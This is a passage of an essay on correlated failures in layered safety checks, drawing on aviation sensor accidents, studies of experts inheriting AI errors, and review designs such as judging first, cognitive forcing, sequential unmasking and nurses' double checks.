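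Boeing already knew that a faulty altimeter could make the autothrottle reduce power in flight. According to Albright, the company reasoned that the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert the crew. That reasoning treats the crew as a separate safety layer and overlooks how the fault changed what they saw. Pilots might be very good at noticing a sudden loss of speed in normal flight, but here the loss began as a slowdown they had asked for.

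### XL Airways 888T

A computer with three sensors can reject one that disagrees with the other two. If each sensor independently gives a bad reading on one flight in 10,000, two or more will be bad on about three flights in 100 million. But if a common cause also disables two of them on one flight in a million, this check will fail about 34 times as often, even though each sensor on its own is hardly less reliable.

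XL Airways Flight 888T, an Airbus A320 on a test flight near Perpignan, France, crashed in November 2008 after such a failure. Workers had rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight, leaving them stuck at similar values. The aircraft's computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, because it disagreed with the other two. A shared fault caused the vote to fail, as it did for the simulated reviewers in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*.

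The crew then slowed down at low altitude to check the automatic protection against stalling, while relying on that same protection to keep the test safe. The protection used the frozen readings and never engaged. The stall warning did sound, because it did not depend on the vote, but the crew lost control and all seven people on board died. French investigators also faulted the crew for improvising the test and not stopping it at the minimum speed in their instructions.

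### When the automation lets go, and when it doesn't

Pilots can lose control of an aircraft even after the fault is detected. In June 2009, ice blocked the pitot tubes of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The aircraft had three tubes, but all of them were flying through the same ice. The computers detected that the airspeeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable speeds and a series of alarms. They raised the nose, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew continued to misjudge the situation, and all 228 people on board died. The FAA page lists the accident among those in which a crew misinterpreted unreliable airspeed.

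The Boeing 737 MAX had nearly the opposite problem. A program called MCAS could push the nose down if a single angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the nose was too high, without checking the reading against the sensor on the other side. Faulty readings led to the crashes of Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In both cases the bad sensor also set off the captain's stick shaker and distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct the pressure readings. The crews had to diagnose the automatic nose-down movements while the same fault was producing misleading warnings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS activation and respond quickly. Its simulator tests of this assumption triggered MCAS without simulating the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did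 not face the other alarms. US investigators criticized this omission in 2019. The tests are an example of measuring a miss rate under the wrong conditions, because the pilots' ability to respond depended on what had caused the emergency.

### Remedies

The accidents led to several kinds of changes, each of which protects against a different kind of failure.

Physically separate sources protect against a fault in one of them, but less against a shared cause such as ice, tape or washing. Manufacturers therefore also try to prevent these shared causes. McDonnell Douglas and Airbus supplied brightly coloured static port covers with warning flags while Boeing's instructions still called for paper and tape. The NTSB recommended conspicuous covers after the Aeroperú crash.

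Comparison alarms make disagreements obvious. Boeing eventually added messages that read "IAS DISAGREE", for indicated airspeed, and "ALT DISAGREE", for altitude, along with a checklist for unreliable airspeed. But these alarms can't detect sensors that agree on the wrong value, and with only two sensors they can't identify the bad one. Pilots may also take the lack of an alarm as reassurance, a form of automation bias. The NTSB reports that in a later 757 incident near Baltimore, the crew suspected the captain's air data computer but did not switch sources, because no failure flag had appeared on the captain's airspeed indicator.

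When airspeed readings are unreliable, pilots can set a known nose angle and engine power, which together produce a roughly predictable speed. Neither setting depends on the pitot tubes or static ports. Birgenair's operations manual contained recommended values, but the crew never discussed them. The Aeroperú copilot remarked that the artificial horizons and engine instruments were working, so the crew had the instruments for this method too. Peruvian investigators asked Boeing to give the method more attention in training.

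Pilots also need to respond to some warnings before diagnosing the problem. If the Aeroperú captain had obeyed the ground proximity warning and climbed, he would not have needed to decide which altitude was correct.

Before the 737 MAX returned to service, regulators required MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and shut off if they disagreed substantially. The revised system can act only once each time it detects a high angle, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Boeing also had to provide a working sensor-disagreement alert, which most of the aircraft had lacked, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Shutting off is safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, but a system that has to keep working needs a way to tell which source is right.

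Extra checks and backups can introduce new faults. Ladkin quotes an engineer's warning that testing the pressure system on the ground would require adaptors over the tubes and ports, which someone might forget to remove. He also quotes a pilot who tried to break the glass of a pressure instrument with an axe to let in air, as an improvised backup for blocked ports, but the axe bounced off and went through the aircraft's only artificial horizon.

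### Interference with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is a newer shared source. Jamming drowns out the signals from GPS and similar satellites, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Both have spread around conflict zones, including the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the Baltic. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. The airline association IATA reported that GPS signal losses rose 220% between 2021 and 2024.

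A false satellite signal can corrupt several systems at once. The navigation computers may show the aircraft in the wrong place, the clock may jump, and the terrain warning system may use the wrong part of its map. On some aircraft, satellite data also correct the inertial sensors, so spoofing can corrupt the intended backup as well. Both pilots then see the same wrong position on separate displays.

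Air traffic controllers may see the same false position, because many aircraft broadcast their satellite position to them. A controller who relies on that broadcast can't independently confirm where the aircraft is. The same problem arose with altitude in the Aeroperú case. Radar and ground radio beacons still provide separate measurements of position, but several countries have been closing beacons because satellite navigation seemed to make them unnecessary.

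Spoofing also causes false terrain warnings, sometimes when an aircraft is cruising far above any mountain. A crew that has learned to dismiss these warnings may dismiss a real one, even on a later flight without interference.

### What separate minds can still do

Two people who share a faulty source can still reach different conclusions if other evidence conflicts with it. In the Aeroperú cockpit, both pilots had seen the same wrong airspeeds, but the copilot gave more weight to the stick shaker and argued that the aircraft really was stalling, while the captain called the warning "fictitious". Having a second pilot helped because the stick shaker gave them some independent evidence to disagree about. If every source had been wrong in the same way, they would have had much less reason to doubt the airspeeds.

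Pilots often do catch such faults. The FAA describes a 757 that left Accra, Ghana, in January 2009 with an insect in its left pitot system. The captain noticed the odd airspeed during takeoff and, like Birgenair's captain, carried on. But he switched to the alternate source, and when the autopilot became erratic, the crew returned and landed safely. In 2013, an Airbus A330 crew landed safely at Brisbane with a pitot tube almost completely blocked, after mechanics replaced a computer but missed the blockage. On the evening before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain compared both displays with the standby instrument, worked out that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. The crew then switched off the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down.

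We can't use accident reports to estimate how often cross-checks fail, because crews whose cross-checks succeed are rarely investigated at length. The reports are better evidence of how the failures happen.

The comparison with AI also has limits. Engineers can use an aircraft's wiring diagram to trace which sensor feeds which display, even if the pilots don't know, but nobody has an equally clear diagram of which facts shaped a language model's answer. A faulty airspeed reading also tends to be physically implausible. The Aeroperú captain, for example, wondered how he could be flying so fast with the engines at idle. An AI's summary that leaves out a patient's allergy may not conflict with anything the doctor can see.

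## Does expert judgment drift toward the AI's over years of use?

Cockpit instruments that share a faulty source share it from the day the aircraft is built. An expert may instead start out independent of an AI and come to share its errors by working with it. Discussions of this risk often run together three different changes:

- Deskilling: experts get worse at the task when the AI isn't available.
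- Convergence: experts agree with the AI more often, even when they judge before seeing its answer.
- Inherited error: experts make the AI's own mistakes without its help.

When experts come to agree with the AI on correct answers, they are simply learning. Only adopting the AI's mistakes directly raises the correlation between their failures and the AI's. Deskilling causes experts to miss more errors, but those errors may be spread over the same kinds of case as before.

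### A model of drift

The reviewer from the earlier example, working alone, gets 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, including 40 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong, so the two disagree on 320 questions. If the reviewer's unaided judgment closes 2% of the remaining gap to the AI's each month, 0.98^n of the gap is left after n months, which is 48% after three years. The table compares this drift with two other changes over the same period.

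| | Reviewer's errors alone | AI errors missed, out of 100 | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Deskilling: a quarter more errors of every kind | 375 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Learning: the gap closes only where the AI is right | 166 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Drift: the gap closes everywhere | 197 | 71 | 3.6 |

With drift, the reviewer's unaided accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, while the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches falls from 60% to 29%. An employer who tested unaided accuracy every year would see steady improvement. The ratio also rises with learning, because the reviewer's other errors become rarer, even though no more of the AI's errors get through. The miss rate on the AI's errors is therefore a better warning sign than accuracy or the ratio.

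The 2% monthly rate is only an illustration. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted a model of skill loss to evidence from four fields and got rates that differed about 25-fold. If drift varied that much, say from 0.4% to 10% a month, 87% of the gap would remain after three years at the lowest rate and 2% at the highest. The drift calculation also assumes that the AI stays the same. If its developer replaces it, the reviewer may keep making some of the old AI's mistakes while checking a new one that makes different ones.

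### How experts could come to share an AI's errors

The simplest mechanism is imitation. A radiologist who has watched an AI dismiss a certain kind of shadow five hundred times may start to dismiss it without the AI. Unlike anchoring, which affects the case at hand, a learned habit carries over to later cases.

Experts may also lose skills they no longer practise. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and loses the instinct for spotting strategic omissions. This deskilling makes an expert's errors more correlated with the AI's only if the skills that fade are the ones needed to catch what the AI misses. Trainees taught with an AI may never acquire those skills. If the AI never marks a certain kind of flat growth, a trainee who learned from its marks might not know to look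 for one.

AI output can also enter the standards that experts learn from. If a panel consults an AI while writing a guideline or deciding the correct answers for a set of test cases, the AI's mistakes may become official. People and later AI systems then learn them from the same source. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a loop of this kind, in which biased output shapes people's decisions and those decisions become training data for the next model. Errors in the test answers also hide the problem, because the test then marks the shared mistake as correct.

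Finally, a workforce's judgment can drift toward the AI's even if no individual reviewer's does. Suppose half of a company's reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors and half catch 20%, for an average of 40%. If managers see frequent disagreement with the AI as slowness, some of the better reviewers may leave. Once the better reviewers make up only a quarter of the staff, the average falls to 30%. A study that followed the same individuals for years would not detect this decline.

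### Errors that outlast the AI

In experiments, people have picked up an AI's errors within a single session and repeated them after its advice stopped. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether each tissue image had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI advised some of them. In the second experiment, it was right about 50 of 60 images and wrong about the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light. Participants then judged 25 more images without it. The third experiment had two phases of 40 images each, and people worked with the AI in either the first or the second. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

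| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase (99 people) | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI (98 people) | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI (99 people) | 7% | 37% |

General deskilling can't explain these results, because error rates were 5% or less on every other kind of image with a right answer. The bias also spread to images that the AI had never judged. In the second experiment, when an image had equal numbers of dark and light cells, people who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its bias 58% of the time, compared with 43% for people who had not. In the third experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, and practising without the AI first did not protect people once they started using it.

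Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have been slow to start looking carefully again after relying on it. Slow readjustment would probably wear off, which fits the drop from 35% to 18%, but the third experiment found no significant drop. The participants were students and online volunteers doing an easy, unfamiliar task, so an expert with years of contrary experience might resist more. A follow-up study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning reduced the effect.

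*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a later experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which medical students behaved similarly. Eighty-six students did the same type of task, some with a simulated AI that was accurate on most cases but always wrong on one difficult kind. After the researchers removed the AI, the students who had used it retained its correct guidance but also repeated its systematic error. The same experience thus produced both learning and inherited error, as in the drift model.

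Bias can also pass from people to an AI and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

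Another group then judged new sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's and could then change their own. Before they started working with the classifier, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased, and working with an accurate AI improved people's judgment.

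The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with 3% switched toward "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time. A classifier trained on labels from a field where experts often disagree might therefore turn a slight shared bias into a consistent error. But the experiment covered only a few hundred judgments and did not retrain the classifier on the answers of the people it had influenced.

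### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years of experience, at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on only some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

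Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies afterwards. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

Other changes could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors rushed or tired. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent examining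 the bowel, and that the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

The study's figures for AI-assisted colonoscopies strengthen these doubts. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Either the AI's help did not make up for the lost skill, or the later patients or working conditions made adenomas harder to find. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it, and called for randomized trials.

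A longer Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
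| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, though for adenomas rather than polyps. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, but each doctor used the AI for much less time. The experienced doctors' final-phase colonoscopies took place, on average, only about a year after they joined.

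*Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) analysed four and a half years of diagnoses in Montreal in which doctors judged a polyp's type by eye. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 3.4% a month with AI help and by 1.1% a month without it, though the smaller rise could be chance. This is evidence against a large decline in unaided skill, but it doesn't establish that the AI taught the doctors anything, since they may only have become better at using it.

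There is even less evidence about trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomized trials, notes that every trial measured detection with the AI on and none tested the doctors without it afterwards. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later had better results, but they compared only six doctors.

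Even if the Polish doctors lost skill, they may not have become worse at catching the AI's errors. Doctors who stop searching for the growths that an AI reliably marks will miss more of them when it is off, but the AI would have caught those. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this "skill reallocation" and suggest that doctors may use the freed attention to expose more of the bowel wall. That could make them a better complement to the AI, which can't mark a growth that never appears on camera. In a letter printed beside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov fear the opposite. They cite evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the AI is on, which could make them miss growths that it doesn't mark. Deciding between these views would require knowing which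 growths the doctors missed and whether the AI would have missed them too.

### What Go players learned

The board game Go provides a much longer record. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and players soon had access to similar programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one of these, KataGo, to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

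Players did more than memorize the AI's moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, by which point almost every game has reached a position that no professional has faced before. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* strengthens the case that AI caused the improvement. Korean players who were in the army and had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

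Human Go players' moves have matched an AlphaGo-like program's choices much more often since 2017, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) finds that professionals now leave more interdependent fights unresolved on the board, as the programs do. This change began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so superhuman AI can't be its only cause. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) finds that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves, though the variety of openings has recently declined.

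These studies can't detect errors that people pick up from AI. Shin and colleagues used an AI to score the moves, so a mistake that players had learned from AI would probably count as a good move. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise treats a shrinking gap between human and AI decisions as improvement. That is reasonable in Go, where the programs are far stronger than any person. But the gap also shrinks by half in the drift model, partly because the reviewer adopts the AI's errors.

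### Language models and the missing comparison

AlphaGo's successors could give Go players ideas from outside human tradition because they learned by playing against themselves, whereas language models learn largely from human writing. There is little evidence yet about how years of using language models affect experts. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) examined whether writers work to maintain their skills but did not measure the skills themselves, partly because people may not notice their own decline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot shifted their opinions toward the ones it suggested. Opinions often have no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to tell whether this convergence reflects learning or inherited error.

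Several studies of language models have found that people do worse without AI after using it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading made people perform worse and give up more often once they lost it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI over four weeks, and their accuracy on new items, measured just after each discussion, fell from week to week. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that this study had no comparison group without AI. It also describes 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI. None of these results shows whether people's errors became more like the AI's.

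No published study appears to have compared experts' unaided errors with one AI's over several years. The experiments that compared errors directly lasted a single session or a few hundred judgments, and the multi-year studies measured detection, accuracy or style instead.

The closest substitute is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the biases of human forecasters and language models across categories of question. Before ChatGPT's release, the two were strongly correlated (0.87), presumably because the models had learned from the same news and public debate as the forecasters. The correlation later fell to −0.28, although it should have stayed high if forecasters had drifted toward the models. But the mix of questions may have changed, and category averages can't show whether an individual forecaster who consulted a model every day came to share its mistakes.

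## Which ways of organizing review make it more independent?

The most direct way to make review more independent is to have the reviewer judge the case and record an answer before seeing the AI's and comparing the two. That way, the AI can't influence the reviewer's first answer. Both can still make the same mistake if the case is hard for both or if they rely on the same faulty source. Reducing those shared errors takes different evidence or different methods of checking.

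### Judging first

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional findings before revealing the predictions, and could then revise their findings. The table shows how often the participants were right. It covers only the abnormalities on which radiologists usually agree, because those have the most reliable reference answers.

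| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's predictions at once | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, judging first helps radiologists catch more of the AI's errors but lowers their overall accuracy. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, as this one was across all the abnormalities, radiologists who judged first would be about 1.6 percentage points less accurate. A clinic that looked only at overall accuracy would show radiologists the AI's predictions from the start, and they would catch fewer of its mistakes.

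Judging first took the radiologists no extra time (a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, compared with 152 for the other group), probably because both groups had to read the whole image anyway. It would add much more time in work where checking an answer is normally quicker than producing one. For example, a programmer who has to write a function before seeing the AI's version saves little time by using the AI. The radiologists who judged first found the predictions useful for only 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% for the other group.

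Physicians in a randomized trial did about equally well whether they saw an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customized for discussing diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw it and 82% after revising. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, though the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. But the AI alone scored close to 90%, so copying it would have produced a high score. Everett and colleagues did not separate out the cases that the AI got wrong.

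Yan (2026) did separate them in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate mistake. The table shows how often participants chose both the plan and the reason that an expert panel considered best.

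| | Good advice | Misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first (72 people) | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Saw the AI's advice first (76 people) | 66.2% | 37.3% |

When the advice was misleading, people who judged before seeing it did about as well as a third group that had no AI. Judging first did not clearly hurt performance when the advice was good. Real advice is seldom wrong half the time, as it was in this study, so the benefit may differ in size in ordinary work. Still, this is the clearest evidence that the order matters when the AI makes a mistake.

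### When revision brings the correlation back

Yan's participants judged correctly and then changed their minds in 10.3% of their responses to misleading advice. Since 53.5% of the final answers were correct, at most 63.8% of the first answers were correct, so participants abandoned at least 16% of their correct judgments after seeing the AI's advice.

People can be much more willing to switch to an AI's answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered hard reasoning questions from a law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. When the advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, they switched to it 56% of the time. Many of their own answers were also wrong, so not every switch lost a correct one. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. The radiologists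 were experts at a familiar task, while Bo and colleagues' participants got only 36% of the questions right alone and had good reason to doubt themselves.

The effect on a safety layer is easy to calculate. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses a share m of the AI's errors, and abandons a correct judgment with probability s after seeing the AI's answer. Then

final miss rate = m + (1 − m) × s.

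Working alone, the reviewer in the earlier examples misses 40% of the AI's errors. If the reviewer judges first and then gives up 5% of their correct judgments after seeing the AI's answer (s = 5%), the miss rate rises to 43%. If s is 34%, roughly the rate at which radiologists gave up correct judgments in the mammography study with shifted recommendations, it rises to 60%. At 56% it reaches 74%, and the reviewer catches less than half of the errors they would have caught alone.

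An organization can prevent reviewers from deferring to the AI by locking the answer they give before seeing the AI's. Reviewers may still comment afterward, but if the two answers differ, either someone else settles the case or the reviewer has to give new evidence for switching to the AI's answer. A weaker version lets reviewers revise their answer but keeps the first one on file. Reviewers can still defer to the AI, but managers can count how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one.

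### Keeping the reviewer's answer from the AI

People can also influence the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. But in a sample of 29 such cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen a physician's answers, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

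If an AI sees a physician's judgment before giving a supposedly independent second opinion, the physician may take that opinion as confirmation of a mistake. Telling the AI to ignore what it has seen doesn't reliably work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested language models that grade texts and found that their scores shifted towards earlier scores they had seen. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the case where the researchers tried these remedies. A better remedy, which takes little effort, is to run the AI on the case before anyone enters a human answer and store the result where the reviewer can't see it yet.

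### Cognitive forcing

Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forms. In the experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognize that ingredient. Some participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

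When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient to replace this often:

| Condition | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| No AI | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% |

Forcing thus recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost when shown the AI's wrong answers. Across all the meals, it barely changed accuracy (57% with forcing, 56% without). The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to think that committing to an answer works better than waiting for the AI's answer.

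Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so asking users which design they prefer may be a poor way to choose one.

The benefit also depended on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. Both those who enjoy it more and those who enjoy it less got better at spotting the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong. But on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those who enjoy it more clearly improved, from 2% right to 11%. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to the reviewers who are most inclined to accept what they see.

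Tests with language models have given mixed results. Bo and colleagues tried three changes to GPT-4o's advice: a reminder to verify it, coloured highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and an argument that left out the answer. The table shows how people responded on the reasoning questions when the advice differed from their own answer.

| | Rejected wrong advice | Followed correct advice |
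|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Answer left unstated | 63% | 58% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each made people more sceptical of wrong advice, but apparently of correct advice too. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting correct advice, though not when participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that is always there.

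Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before giving their verdict, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and others answered what-if questions about changing one of its steps. People accepted fewer faulty drafts after the assumption questions than after the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked nothing. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, people who answered assumption questions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with people who answered none. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful.

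Another flaw is that GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the assumption questions. This would matter in practice because a model that overlooks an assumption when writing a plan may overlook it again when writing the questions. The reviewer would then think hard about other assumptions and not the one behind the mistake.

### Sequential unmasking and the Mayfield error

Forensic laboratories have faced the same kind of influence between human experts. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI computer searched a database of millions of people and returned 20 candidates with similar prints, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared that Mayfield's print matched, and two colleagues who knew of that conclusion agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and an expert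 appointed by the court also endorsed the match. But the Spanish police then identified the print as that of an Algerian man.

The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. The two prints were unusually similar, and once the examiners noticed this, they began to see further details in the unclear Madrid print that Mayfield's clear one had suggested to them. The first examiner's verdict then influenced the colleagues who checked the match, so the agreement of three examiners was little more evidence than the verdict of one.

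Sequential unmasking is designed to prevent this by revealing information only when the examiner needs it:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. If the examiner changes the recorded features after that, the file keeps both versions and the reason.
4. In blind verification, a second examiner repeats these steps without knowing what the first one concluded.

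The last step works only if the second examiner can't guess the first examiner's conclusion. If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner knows that the first found a match, so the laboratory has to include some non-matches. Similarly, a reviewer who receives only the cases that an AI has marked as safe knows the AI's answer without being told.

A small experiment after the Mayfield case suggests how strong the influence can be. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said it was the pair wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

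Even blind verification might not have prevented Mayfield's misidentification. A computer that searches millions of people's prints for the closest candidates will sometimes find a stranger's print that would confuse any examiner, including one who doesn't know the first verdict. An independent check did catch the error. Spanish police told the FBI in April, about three weeks before the arrest, that the prints did not match, but the FBI treated the disagreement as a mistake by the Spanish police and sent an examiner to Madrid to defend its conclusion.

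### Double checks of medication

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, describes how to make the two checks independent. After the first nurse prepares the dose, the second compares it directly with the original order and learns the result of the first nurse's check only after finishing their own.

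In practice, this rarely happens. The review cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse had primed the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement. These primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors, and the independent ones were too rare to show whether they do.

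Nurses may also leave out parts of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid administration, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

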